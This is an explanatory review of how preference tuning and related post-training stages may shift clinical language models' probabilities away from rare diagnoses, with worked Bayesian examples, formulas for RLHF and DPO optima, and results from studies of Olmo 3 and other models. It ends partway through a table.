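# Do preference-tuned clinical language models underweight rare diagnoses?

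## Base rates, rare diseases and how clinical language models are trained

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict text. Given a description of a patient, it can list diseases that might explain the findings, and both doctors and patients use models this way. Before release, a developer normally trains the model further, first on example answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. This last step, called preference tuning, makes the model more useful in conversation. It may also make the model favour answers that look familiar, which in medicine are usually common diseases. If so, it would put people with rare diseases at a disadvantage, and perhaps also people with unusual symptoms of a common disease.

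A low score on rare diseases cannot settle whether this happens, because a model can rank a rare disease low for good reasons.

### Rare diseases and atypical presentations

The legal definition of a rare disease varies by jurisdiction. In the European Union, *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000), which rewards companies for developing medicines for rare diseases, sets the threshold at no more than five in 10,000 people. A successor regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and applies mostly from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for paediatric research. Article 63 of the pre-adoption text kept the same threshold, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. In the United States, the FDA defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. RAPS, a society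 for regulatory professionals, points out that this number stays fixed while the population grows. With about 340 million Americans, it is now equivalent to roughly 6 in 10,000. China's national catalogue is much stricter. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives its limits as 1 in 500,000 people or 1 in 10,000 newborns.

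Rare diseases are common when taken together. The FDA counts more than 10,000 of them, affecting about one American in ten, and the European Medicines Agency's page *Orphan designation* puts the European share at one in twelve. A doctor should therefore quite often consider that a patient may have some rare disease, even though any particular one is usually unlikely. The European agency adds that fewer than 1,000 rare diseases have been studied enough to provide even minimal scientific knowledge. A language model has little text to learn from about the rest, which could lower its accuracy before any tuning begins. But some of the agency's examples of rare diseases, such as cystic fibrosis and acute myeloid leukaemia, are well known.

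An atypical presentation is a case of a disease, common or rare, that lacks its usual findings or has unusual ones, such as a heart attack with nausea and fatigue but no chest pain. Atypical presentations and rare diseases test a diagnostician differently. A rare disease has a low base rate, or pre-test probability (how common it is among patients like this one, before anyone considers the findings), so the diagnosis has to rest on the findings. In the atypical heart attack, the findings are weak evidence, and the high base rate should keep the diagnosis under consideration. A model that relied too much on base rates would miss the rare disease and might well catch the heart attack, while one that relied too much on textbook descriptions would tend to do the opposite. A tilt "toward the familiar" could therefore mean too much reliance on either base rates or textbook descriptions.

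### Weighing a common disease against a rare one

Diagnostic reasoning usually produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides this reasoning into generating candidates from the first findings, testing each candidate by what it would predict, and combining the evidence to find the most probable one. A rare disease can be missing from the list or ranked too low.

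How low is too low is a matter of arithmetic. Take patients with some complaint, of whom 1 in 100 has a common disease C and 1 in 10,000 has a rare disease R. One patient's findings are 50 times more probable under R than under C. That factor of 50 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the base rates by it:

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{findings})}{P(C \mid \text{findings})} = \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/100} \times 50 = \frac{1}{2}$$

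Of a million people with the complaint, 10,000 have C and 100 have R. If the findings appear in 1% of the people with C and half of those with R, then 100 people with C and 50 with R have the findings. If C and R are the only candidates, a patient with the findings therefore has about a 33% probability of having R and a 67% probability of having C.

C therefore belongs at the top of the list, and only a likelihood ratio above 100 would change that. Models are usually measured by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the model's first k answers. A model that ranks C first is right about two of every three patients with these findings, but its top-1 accuracy would be 0% on a test made up only of patients with R. A model that always ranked R first would score 100% on that test, even though it would be wrong about most patients with these findings. Both models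 would score 100% on top-2 accuracy.

The choice of k also matters in real tests. In *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models, all since superseded, 152 cases of rare disease and asked for up to five ranked diagnoses for each. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, ranked the right disease first in 36.8% of cases and in its top five in 57.2%. More than a third of its top-five successes would therefore count as failures under top-1 scoring. Some of those lower rankings may have been reasonable, but rankings alone can't show whether they were, and Ao and colleagues list the lack of probability estimates as a limitation.

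Underweighting a diagnosis is the error of giving it less probability, or a lower rank, than the base rates and findings together warrant. A model that gives R a probability of 1% in the example underweights it. That probability means odds of 1 to 99, almost the same as the odds before anyone examined the patient, so the model has in effect ignored the findings.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still underweight a rare disease. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often it turns out to be right; when a calibrated model gives 30%, it is right three times in ten. Suppose a model gives R a probability of 1% for every one of the 10,100 people who have either disease. A hundred of them have R, so the model is very nearly perfectly calibrated. The underweighting shows up only among the 150 people with the telling findings, 50 of whom have R. A useful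 check therefore has to compare patients with similar findings.

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Complaints that models neglect rare diseases tend to run three claims together.

The most modest claim about underweighting is that models are less accurate on rare cases than on common ones. To show this, a researcher needs to include both kinds of case in the same test, score them the same way, and preferably match them for how much the case descriptions reveal about the diagnosis.

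The claim that models give rare diseases less weight than the evidence warrants is a stronger one, and accuracy can't establish it. Researchers need the model's probabilities, or at least its rankings, and a standard to compare them with. That standard can be base rates and likelihood ratios for the patients in question, or outcomes in a representative sample of patients with the same findings. The prompt must also allow common diseases as answers. Zhong and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to act as a specialist in rare diseases and say which rare disease was most likely. If the candidates are one common disease and one rare one, this prompt rules out the common one, and the rare one should get a probability of 100%. The answer therefore doesn't show how the model would have weighed the two.

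Another claim is that a model gives rare diseases less weight after tuning than it did before. Testing this requires comparing versions of the same model from before and after tuning, using the same cases and the same method of extracting probabilities. Attributing the change to preference tuning in particular also requires separating its effect from that of every other training stage.

Underweighting and a loss of weight in tuning can each occur without the other. In the example, where R deserves 33%, the possibilities look like this:

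| Probability of R before tuning | Probability of R after tuning | Underweighted after tuning? | Lost weight in tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | No | No |
| 60% | 33% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 1% | Yes | No |
| 33% | 1% | Yes | Yes |

After tuning, all four models rank C first, so their top-1 accuracy on patients with R is zero. In the model whose probability for R fell from 60% to 33%, tuning corrected an overestimate. On a test of rare diseases, this correction would look like damage, because the model's top-1 accuracy on R fell from 100% to zero.

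### From pretraining to preference tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The resulting base model contains a good deal of medicine, but it continues text and has had little training in answering questions. The best-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with the training data and the intermediate versions, or checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then training on long documents. The team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so even this base model is not a completely clean baseline for measuring the effects of later training.

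Developers of medical models sometimes add continued pretraining on clinical text. Ren and colleagues cite EHR-R1, whose makers used 3.5 million patient records. The term "base model" needs some care in the medical literature because Zhong and colleagues use it for the model before distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on example answers, and when the examples pair instructions with responses, this is usually called instruction tuning. Medical experts wrote or checked the examples for Google's Med-PaLM, but expert time is expensive, and Ren and colleagues find it more common to copy the reasoning of a stronger "teacher" model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of the SFT examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version.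 Chat models of that kind had already been through preference tuning. A tendency they acquired there could pass to the student model during SFT, before its own preference tuning began, which makes the cause of the tendency harder to identify.

Preference tuning trains a model to favour answers that human or automated raters preferred. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score an answer. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that the answers it writes score higher. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the objective as a quality score together with a KL term. The KL term is a penalty,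 with strength β, that keeps the tuned model close to the reference model it started from. In theory, the tuned model ends up with the reference model's probabilities, shifted toward answers with high reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It does not use a separate reward model.

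Neither method tests whether 33% was the right figure for R. A rater chooses the answer they prefer, perhaps for its diagnosis and perhaps for its tone, so a lot depends on who rates and how. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) explains that for MedXIAOHE, a medical model that reads images as well as text, medically trained annotators fact-check candidate answers and then rank them. They consult the outputs of several models and the points on which those models agree. This should catch plain errors, but it is less clear that it would lead annotators to favor a correct rare diagnosis that most of the models had missed.

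The remaining stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a key and human preferences play no part. *InfiMed2* (2026) uses a pool of 21,529 questions, most of them about medical images and 2,000 from the US medical licensing exam. The model answers each question eight times, and the reward is 90% for accuracy and 10% for correct formatting. The developers favoured questions that the model got right three to five times out of eight and cut back those it almost never solved. Questions about rare diseases are probably concentrated among those it almost never solved, in which case they receive little of this training.

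A checkable reward could also lower R's probability, even without any preference for familiar diagnoses in the training process. Suppose the training cases occurred at clinical frequencies and each correct diagnosis earned one point. For patients with the findings in the example, a model that always answers C would average 2/3 of a point. A model that answers C two thirds of the time and R one third, matching the true probabilities, would average 5/9. Training would therefore favour the first model, which never mentions R. Exam questions do not follow clinical frequencies, so the effect in practice could be smaller or even reversed. A fall in R's probability after reinforcement learning would not by itself show that human raters caused it.

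### Which models go through which stages

General chat models usually go through the full sequence. Ettinger and colleagues trained both Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For Think, the last stage also covers some prompts without a checkable answer. Other developers use a different order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Apertus 1.5, an open model, through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage. Less is known about closed models. OpenAI states in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but outsiders cannot run the model from before tuning.

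Medical models vary more, and many get reinforcement learning without any preference data.

| Model | Purpose | Training after general pretraining | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | General | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | General, for research | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards only | Ettinger and colleagues |
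| Apertus 1.5 8B | General | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment stage | *Represented but misread* |
| MedFound | Medical | Continued pretraining, SFT, DPO on expert preferences | Ren and colleagues |
| MedXIAOHE | Medical | Midtraining, SFT, reinforcement learning; annotators supply preference rankings | *MedXIAOHE* |
| InfiMed2 4B | Medical | SFT, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | *InfiMed2* |

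Most medical models start from a general model, so preference tuning may have affected even those with no preference stage of their own. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) lists MedGemma, Bio-Medical-Llama-3 and several others beside the general families they came from, such as Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a medical model started from the chat version of a general model, it inherits whatever effects preference tuning had on that version. Comparing the two models would then miss those effects.

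The claim about tuning is easiest to test on Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version, all trained from one base model. Six of them are RL-Zero variants, which skip SFT and DPO and so can serve as a control. If rare diseases lost weight in these variants too, Olmo's preference tuning could not be the reason.

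## Why preference tuning could favour common diagnoses

In theory, preference tuning can turn a slight majority among raters into near-certainty in the model. If raters lean even a little toward answers that name common diseases, a rare disease can lose almost all of its probability. The same effect would favour the rare disease if raters leaned the other way.

### The objective and its solution

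In RLHF, the training algorithm looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where y is an answer, r(y) is the reward model's score for it, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The first term is the average score of the model's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best solution would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. With it, the best solution is

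$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence, so the reward changes the model's odds as a likelihood ratio changes a doctor's. But the reward reflects which answer people liked, whereas a doctor's ratio comes from the patient's findings.

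Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired choices. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′, the fitted scores satisfy

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put these scores into the solution above. For two competing answers, the result is

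$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum, so the result applies to both methods. With more than two answers, p becomes the share of raters who like that answer best.

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, and at a β of 0.1 the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues had already derived a similar effect, which they named "preference collapse", in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They showed that it can occur even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, so better reward models would not remove it.

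### What happens to C and R

Take the patient from the earlier example, whose findings warrant a probability of 33% for the rare disease R and 67% for the common disease C. Suppose the reference model has these probabilities exactly right and answers with a single diagnosis. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that names C and β is 0.1, the odds after tuning are

$$\frac{P(R)}{P(C)} = \frac{1}{2} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{115}$$

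The probability of R falls from 33% to about 0.9%. The raters' preference acts as a likelihood ratio of about 58 in favour of C, which slightly more than cancels the ratio of 50 in favour of R from the patient's findings. The model therefore ends up close to the odds of 1 to 100 for R that held before anyone examined the patient.

If 60% of raters prefer the answer that names R, its probability rises to about 97%, which is also badly wrong. Only an even split leaves it at 33%. This is the probability of R after tuning for several splits and values of β:

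| β | 60% prefer C | 51% prefer C | Even split | 51% prefer R | 60% prefer R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% | 33% | 34% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 25% | 33% | 43% | 97% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | 0.9% | 33% | 96% | almost 100% |

A majority of 51% at a β of 0.01 does as much damage as a majority of 60% at 0.1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call an even lower value, 0.001, commonly used. But a quoted β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio of the two enters the formula. The table assumes the scale that the Bradley–Terry fit produces.

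GX-Chen and colleagues also give the reward gap at which an answer that was less probable before tuning becomes as probable as its rival. For R, the gap is β times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.07 when β is 0.1. A 51.7% majority for R would produce that gap.

Splits this close are probably common. Korbak and colleagues cite rates of agreement between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. If every comparison split 80 to 20, two raters picked at random would agree 68% of the time, so if some comparisons are more lopsided, others must be closer to even. People also sometimes change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. These were general comparisons, though, and medical raters may agree more.

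Some exaggeration of the majority view can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that if raters disagree because some of them make random errors, sharpening the result works like a majority vote. This helps when the clinical findings settle the diagnosis. But when the findings leave a one-in-three chance of R, disagreement among raters may reflect true uncertainty that a majority vote would hide.

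### Where a majority for the common disease could come from

Preference tuning can underweight R even when raters are unbiased. Suppose developers build their preference pairs from patients with confirmed diagnoses and always mark the confirmed diagnosis as the better answer. Two thirds of the patients with these findings have C, so C is preferred in two thirds of the comparisons. At a β of 0.1, the odds of R become 1/2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 to 2,048, and its probability falls to about 0.05%, even though every label is correct and a third of these patients have R. The reference model's probabilities already reflected how common C and R are among such patients, and training in effect counted the same information ten more times.

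The result therefore depends on the mix of training cases as well as the raters' taste. The same procedure would leave R at 33% if there were equal numbers of C and R patients, and would raise it to 97% if 60% were R patients.

Developers of medical models do build pairs in roughly this way. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a paper on models that read medical images, reports that developers commonly use the reference answer from SFT as the preferred one because expert annotation is expensive. The paper also describes a problem with this method that has little to do with how common a disease is. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured than the model's own, and after DPO, the model copied their length without becoming more accurate. Pairs that mostly teach style may barely affect the choice between C and R.

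The choice of rater can reverse which answers the majority of ratings favour. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of AI support for inpatient decisions, clinicians compared answers on spine cases and favoured those of the medical model CLR-voyance-8B in 85.6% of decisive verdicts. All but one of the off-the-shelf preference models tested matched the clinicians' consensus on the spine cases less than 15% of the time. On obesity cases, the preference models matched it 72% to 80% of the time. Both groups compared whole answers, so the results do not show how either would judge a rare diagnosis. But training on most of the preference models' ratings of the spine cases would have pushed a model in nearly the opposite direction from training on the clinicians' ratings.

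Developers can also choose preference pairs that push a model toward rarer answers. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers from a model and scored them with a reward model. They used the most unusual high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the most ordinary low-scoring answer as the rejected one, then ran the usual DPO algorithm at a β of 0.1. When the task was to invent a person, the attributes were up to 45.6% more diverse than after standard DPO, and quality did not fall. The experiment is little guide to accuracy in medicine, because invented people have no true base rates to match, but it shows that the same algorithm can spread probability out or concentrate it, depending on the pairs.

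### Typicality bias

Raters could lean toward common diseases because of typicality bias. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have this bias, meaning that they prefer typical text even when it is no better. They base the proposal on psychologists' findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

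To measure it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and estimated how strongly typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token that a base model gave each answer. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of the higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

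*Verbalized Sampling* also tests five smaller base models on four preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the answers in each pair were not matched for correctness and a base model may assign higher probability to correct answers.

The HelpSteer result is fairly convincing as a correlation, but part of it may reflect raters' preference for good writing. A clear, complete answer deserves a higher helpfulness rating than a muddled one that is equally correct, and a base model will often assign the clear one a higher probability too. The test also covered general questions, so it can't establish whether doctors who compare two plausible diagnoses prefer the more familiar one.

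If the bias does exist, its effect on the tuned model follows in two steps. First, write the reward as the true quality of the answer plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Then put this into the solution of the RLHF objective. The bonus turns into an extra power of the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

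Any positive α makes the power greater than 1. If raters consider the answers that name C and R equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power changes their relative odds. At a power of 2, R-to-C odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 4, and R's probability falls from 33% to 20%.

The measured α of 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula, because the estimate used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, doing so would give a power of 6.7 and reduce R to about 1%. Suppose instead that two answers of 100 tokens each differ only in the diagnosis, and the one with C is twice as probable. The difference in average log-probability per token is then tiny, so the effective power is only about 1.06 and R stays above 32%. For an answer of about six tokens, such as a bare diagnosis, the power would be close to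 2, if the estimate holds for such short answers. Under this theory, the effect could therefore be anywhere from negligible to serious, and a developer would have to measure it.

The base model's probability for an answer depends on this patient's findings, so a typical answer is not always a common disease. If the findings had pointed to R strongly enough for the reference model to give it 67%, a power of 2 would have raised that to 80%. Typicality bias works against whichever diagnosis starts with the lower probability. That is more often a rare disease, because its base rate is low, but a common disease that presents atypically could be underweighted in the same way.

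The bias should matter most when raters can't tell which diagnosis is right. A rater who knows that a biopsy confirmed R has a strong reason to prefer that answer, and a slight bias toward familiar diagnoses would seldom outweigh it.

### What sharpening does not change

Raising all the probabilities to the same power widens the gaps between answers but keeps their order, so C is ahead of R both before and after tuning. A model that always gives its most probable answer will name C both times, and its top-1 accuracy will not change. A majority preference among raters, however, can reverse the order. If the reference model gave R 60% and 60% of raters preferred C, tuning would reduce R to about 2.5%.

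The loss from sharpening shows up when someone samples several answers. If R has a probability of 33%, it has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent answers. That chance falls to 89% if R's probability is 20%, and to 8% if it is 0.9%.

Sharpening preserves the ranking of whole answers, but not necessarily of diseases, because several answers can name the same disease. Suppose the model has four equally likely ways of writing C, at one sixth each, and a single way of writing R, at one third. Squaring these probabilities gives each version of C a weight of 1/36, or 1/9 for all four, and R also gets 1/9, so sharpening raises R from 33% to 50%. Researchers who test the theory should therefore add up the probabilities of all the names for a disease.

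In a ranked differential diagnosis, the whole list is a single answer, so training sharpens the choice between lists rather than between individual diagnoses. If there are only two possible lists and the reference model gives the one that includes R 70% of the time, a power of 2 raises that share to 84%. If it gives that list 30% of the time, the share drops to 16%. A list that puts C first and R second stays the most probable under any amount of sharpening if it was the most probable to begin with. *Verbalized Sampling* relies on a similar point for its prompting method, which asks for several answers and their probabilities in one response.

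Medical raters may also prefer thorough lists, and a doctor could reasonably favour one that includes a rare but dangerous disease. If the reference model includes R in 30% of its lists and 60% of raters prefer the lists with R, then at a β of 0.1 the tuned model will include it about 96% of the time. That would help patients with R and raise top-k accuracy. But a model could learn to list R for every patient with the complaint, whatever the findings, which would not make it better at using the evidence.

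These objections make harm to rare diagnoses less certain, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gives a reason why R might become less likely relative to C even if raters are evenly split. In reinforcement learning, the size of an answer's update depends on how often the model gives that answer, so the more frequent of two equally good answers gains faster. The update also depends on how far the answer's score exceeds the model's current average, so this happens only if the model also gives some worse answers. If C and R were the only possible answers and scored the same, neither would beat the average, so neither would gain.

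The KL penalty works against this drift. Sinha and colleagues say it needs careful tuning to do so, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum under the penalty keeps equally rewarded answers at their original odds, whatever the value of β. They can both be right, because Sinha and colleagues describe how the model changes during training, and real training stops before it reaches the optimum. Stopping early also limits the damage from a lopsided majority, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it can't remove the bias entirely, because the training target is itself biased.

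Variety can fall after tuning whether the rare diagnosis becomes less likely or more likely. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the patient in the example, this chance is 56% before tuning. It increases to 98% if R falls to 0.9%, and to 94% if R rises to 97%. To tell which happened, a researcher has to measure the probability of the rare disease itself. Skobelev and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning on too little data can leave a model with either too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset.

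### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues propose a fix called Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty does two jobs at once: it keeps the model's answers probable under the reference model, and it encourages variety. Soft Preference Learning gives each job its own weight. With β for closeness to the reference model and λ for variety, the optimum for two answers becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\, p^{1/\lambda}$$

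Setting λ equal to β gives back standard tuning. A larger λ flattens the result, much like raising the sampling temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random), except that it acts on whole answers and not on one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues call the ratio of λ to β the global temperature. At a β of 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities for R:

| Method | 60% prefer C | Even split | 60% prefer R |
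|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning | 0.9% | 33% | 97% |
| Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 2 | 8.5% | 41% | 84% |
| Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 10 | 38% | 48% | 58% |

Soft Preference Learning undoes most of the exaggeration. But in the middle column it raises R too high, while standard tuning leaves it at the correct 33%. At a global temperature of 10, λ is 1, and the model nearly reproduces the raters' split and retains little of the information in the reference model. Slocum and colleagues describe such a model as well calibrated, meaning that its outputs match the distribution of preferences in the population. For a diagnosis, the probabilities would have to match patients' outcomes instead.

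Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration against correct answers. They tuned a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on a large general preference dataset, then gave it multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Standard DPO made the model's calibration worse. As the global temperature used in training increased, calibration became better than with DPO, and soon better than before preference tuning, at similar accuracy. Temperatures slightly above 1 improved both accuracy and calibration over DPO. This is good evidence that preference tuning can damage a model's probabilities and that changing the objective can repair them. Slocum and colleagues did not test the method on diagnosis, where there are many more than four possible answers and the model has to generate them itself.

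In the mathematics experiments, a global temperature of 1.1 cut the success rate on a single attempt at easy grade-school problems from 34% to 24%. On hard problems with 128 attempts, the same temperature raised the share solved from 49% to 58%. If diagnosis works similarly, a model with flatter output probabilities would do worse on routine cases when it gives one answer, but better on difficult cases when someone can check a long list of candidates.

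Other proposed fixes do not aim for the probability that the patient's findings warrant. Xiao and colleagues designed a penalty to make the model match the raters' split exactly, so R would get 40% if 60% of raters preferred C. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the measured mismatch with the reward model's preferences by about 29%. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers become equally probable. If C and R both counted as good, R would get 50%, so its probability would be overestimated instead of underestimated.

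## Base and tuned models compared: Olmo 3, Cross-Care and clinical fine-tuning

The studies closest to a direct test of preference tuning don't compare its effects on common and rare diagnoses. Some follow a model through its training but test it on questions about mathematics, trivia or trees. Others use medical questions but don't sort the results by how common each disease is. The studies do indicate that tuning usually makes a model's answers less varied, and that much of this change happens in SFT, before preference tuning starts. They also indicate that preference tuning can make a model overconfident in its first answer, which would lower the probability of whichever diagnosis comes second.

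### How Olmo 3's answers became less varied

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 15 non-medical tasks, including summarising news, solving maths problems, writing code and stories, and discussing contested values. Each checkpoint answered each prompt 16 times. A separate language model converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the average distance between these lists measured variety.

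This is how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Olmo 3 line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no SFT) | (no DPO) | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during SFT, when it trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and a second round of SFT on examples from a wider range of sources raised its variety from 38% to 62%. The effect of SFT on variety therefore depended on the dataset. DPO then reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had little left.

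If rare diagnoses disappeared in proportion to general variety, preference tuning would account for about a third of their loss in Instruct and very little in Think. Some of the variety lost during SFT could still be an indirect effect of preference tuning, since Instruct's teachers included GPT models that had already been preference-tuned. Olmo's preference pairs also reflect human preferences imperfectly, because a GPT model judged some of the pairs used for Instruct.

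The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning alone does little harm to variety, but RL-Zero is a weak control. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because the training changed it so little. Variety also depended on the type of reward. The models kept 99% of the base model's variety when the reward was for following instructions, and 88% when it was for working code. In the Instruct line, where reinforcement learning came after SFT and DPO, it removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's level on GSM8K. A reward for correct answers can therefore narrow a model's output considerably, as the argument about checkable rewards predicts.

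The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that this did not restore variety. That holds for most tasks, but not for summaries. In their detailed scores, the final Think model's score on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35.

These scores can fall without rare diagnoses disappearing. Two sentences that differ only in the name of a disease may get very similar lists of numbers, so a switch from the rare disease R to the common disease C might barely change the scores. The researchers also used a sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words however the model was trained. If a single word decided between C and R, that setting alone would cut R's share of the answers from 33% to 24%.

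### Lost variety and lost errors

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it is an improvement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures variety again among only the correct answers, on six tasks with checkable answers. If the drop disappears, tuning only removed errors. Less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, both sets of coding problems. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths and 83% for a test of following precise instructions. Tuning therefore removed errors and also narrowed the range of correct answers, in proportions that depended on the task.

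This method would be misleading if applied to diagnosis. In the running example, R is the wrong answer for two thirds of the patients with the findings, so a model that stopped naming R altogether would seem to have removed mostly errors, and the harm would be visible only in the probability it gives R.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models converged on the misconception. Majority voting would also make R less likely to be chosen. Even if a model named R in exactly a third of its answers, R would win an outright majority of 16 answers only about 5% of the time. A clinic that ran a model repeatedly and kept the most frequent diagnosis would therefore rarely see R, whether or not tuning had damaged the model.

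The base model is also a questionable standard for how varied answers should be. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared four instruction-tuned models with people. They gave the models questions from three large opinion surveys and told each model which demographic group to answer as. For three of the four, two of the model's answers typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two real respondents' answers did. On programming problems, two models wrote programs that were less varied in structure than those of human programmers, and two wrote programs that were more varied. Qwen3.5-4B was less varied than people on the surveys but more varied on the programming problems.

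Further fine-tuning on human survey answers corrected the problem in all four models. The typical match rate came within 10% of the human rate with more than about 3,000 examples. With fewer examples, the model that started closest to the human rate became much too uniform before it recovered.

For diagnosis, the equivalent standard would be the confirmed diagnoses of real patients with the same findings. By that standard, a model could have lost a lot of variety since pretraining and still spread its probability over too many diseases.

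### Movement toward the usual answer

Variety scores do not identify which answers a model has stopped giving. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) examined this by asking 105 models for a one-word example of each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and vegetables. The models' answers were very similar, with oak making up 95% of the trees and carrot 92% of the vegetables. Parikh then asked open models the same questions at each stage of training and counted how often they gave the most common answer among the original 105.

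| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
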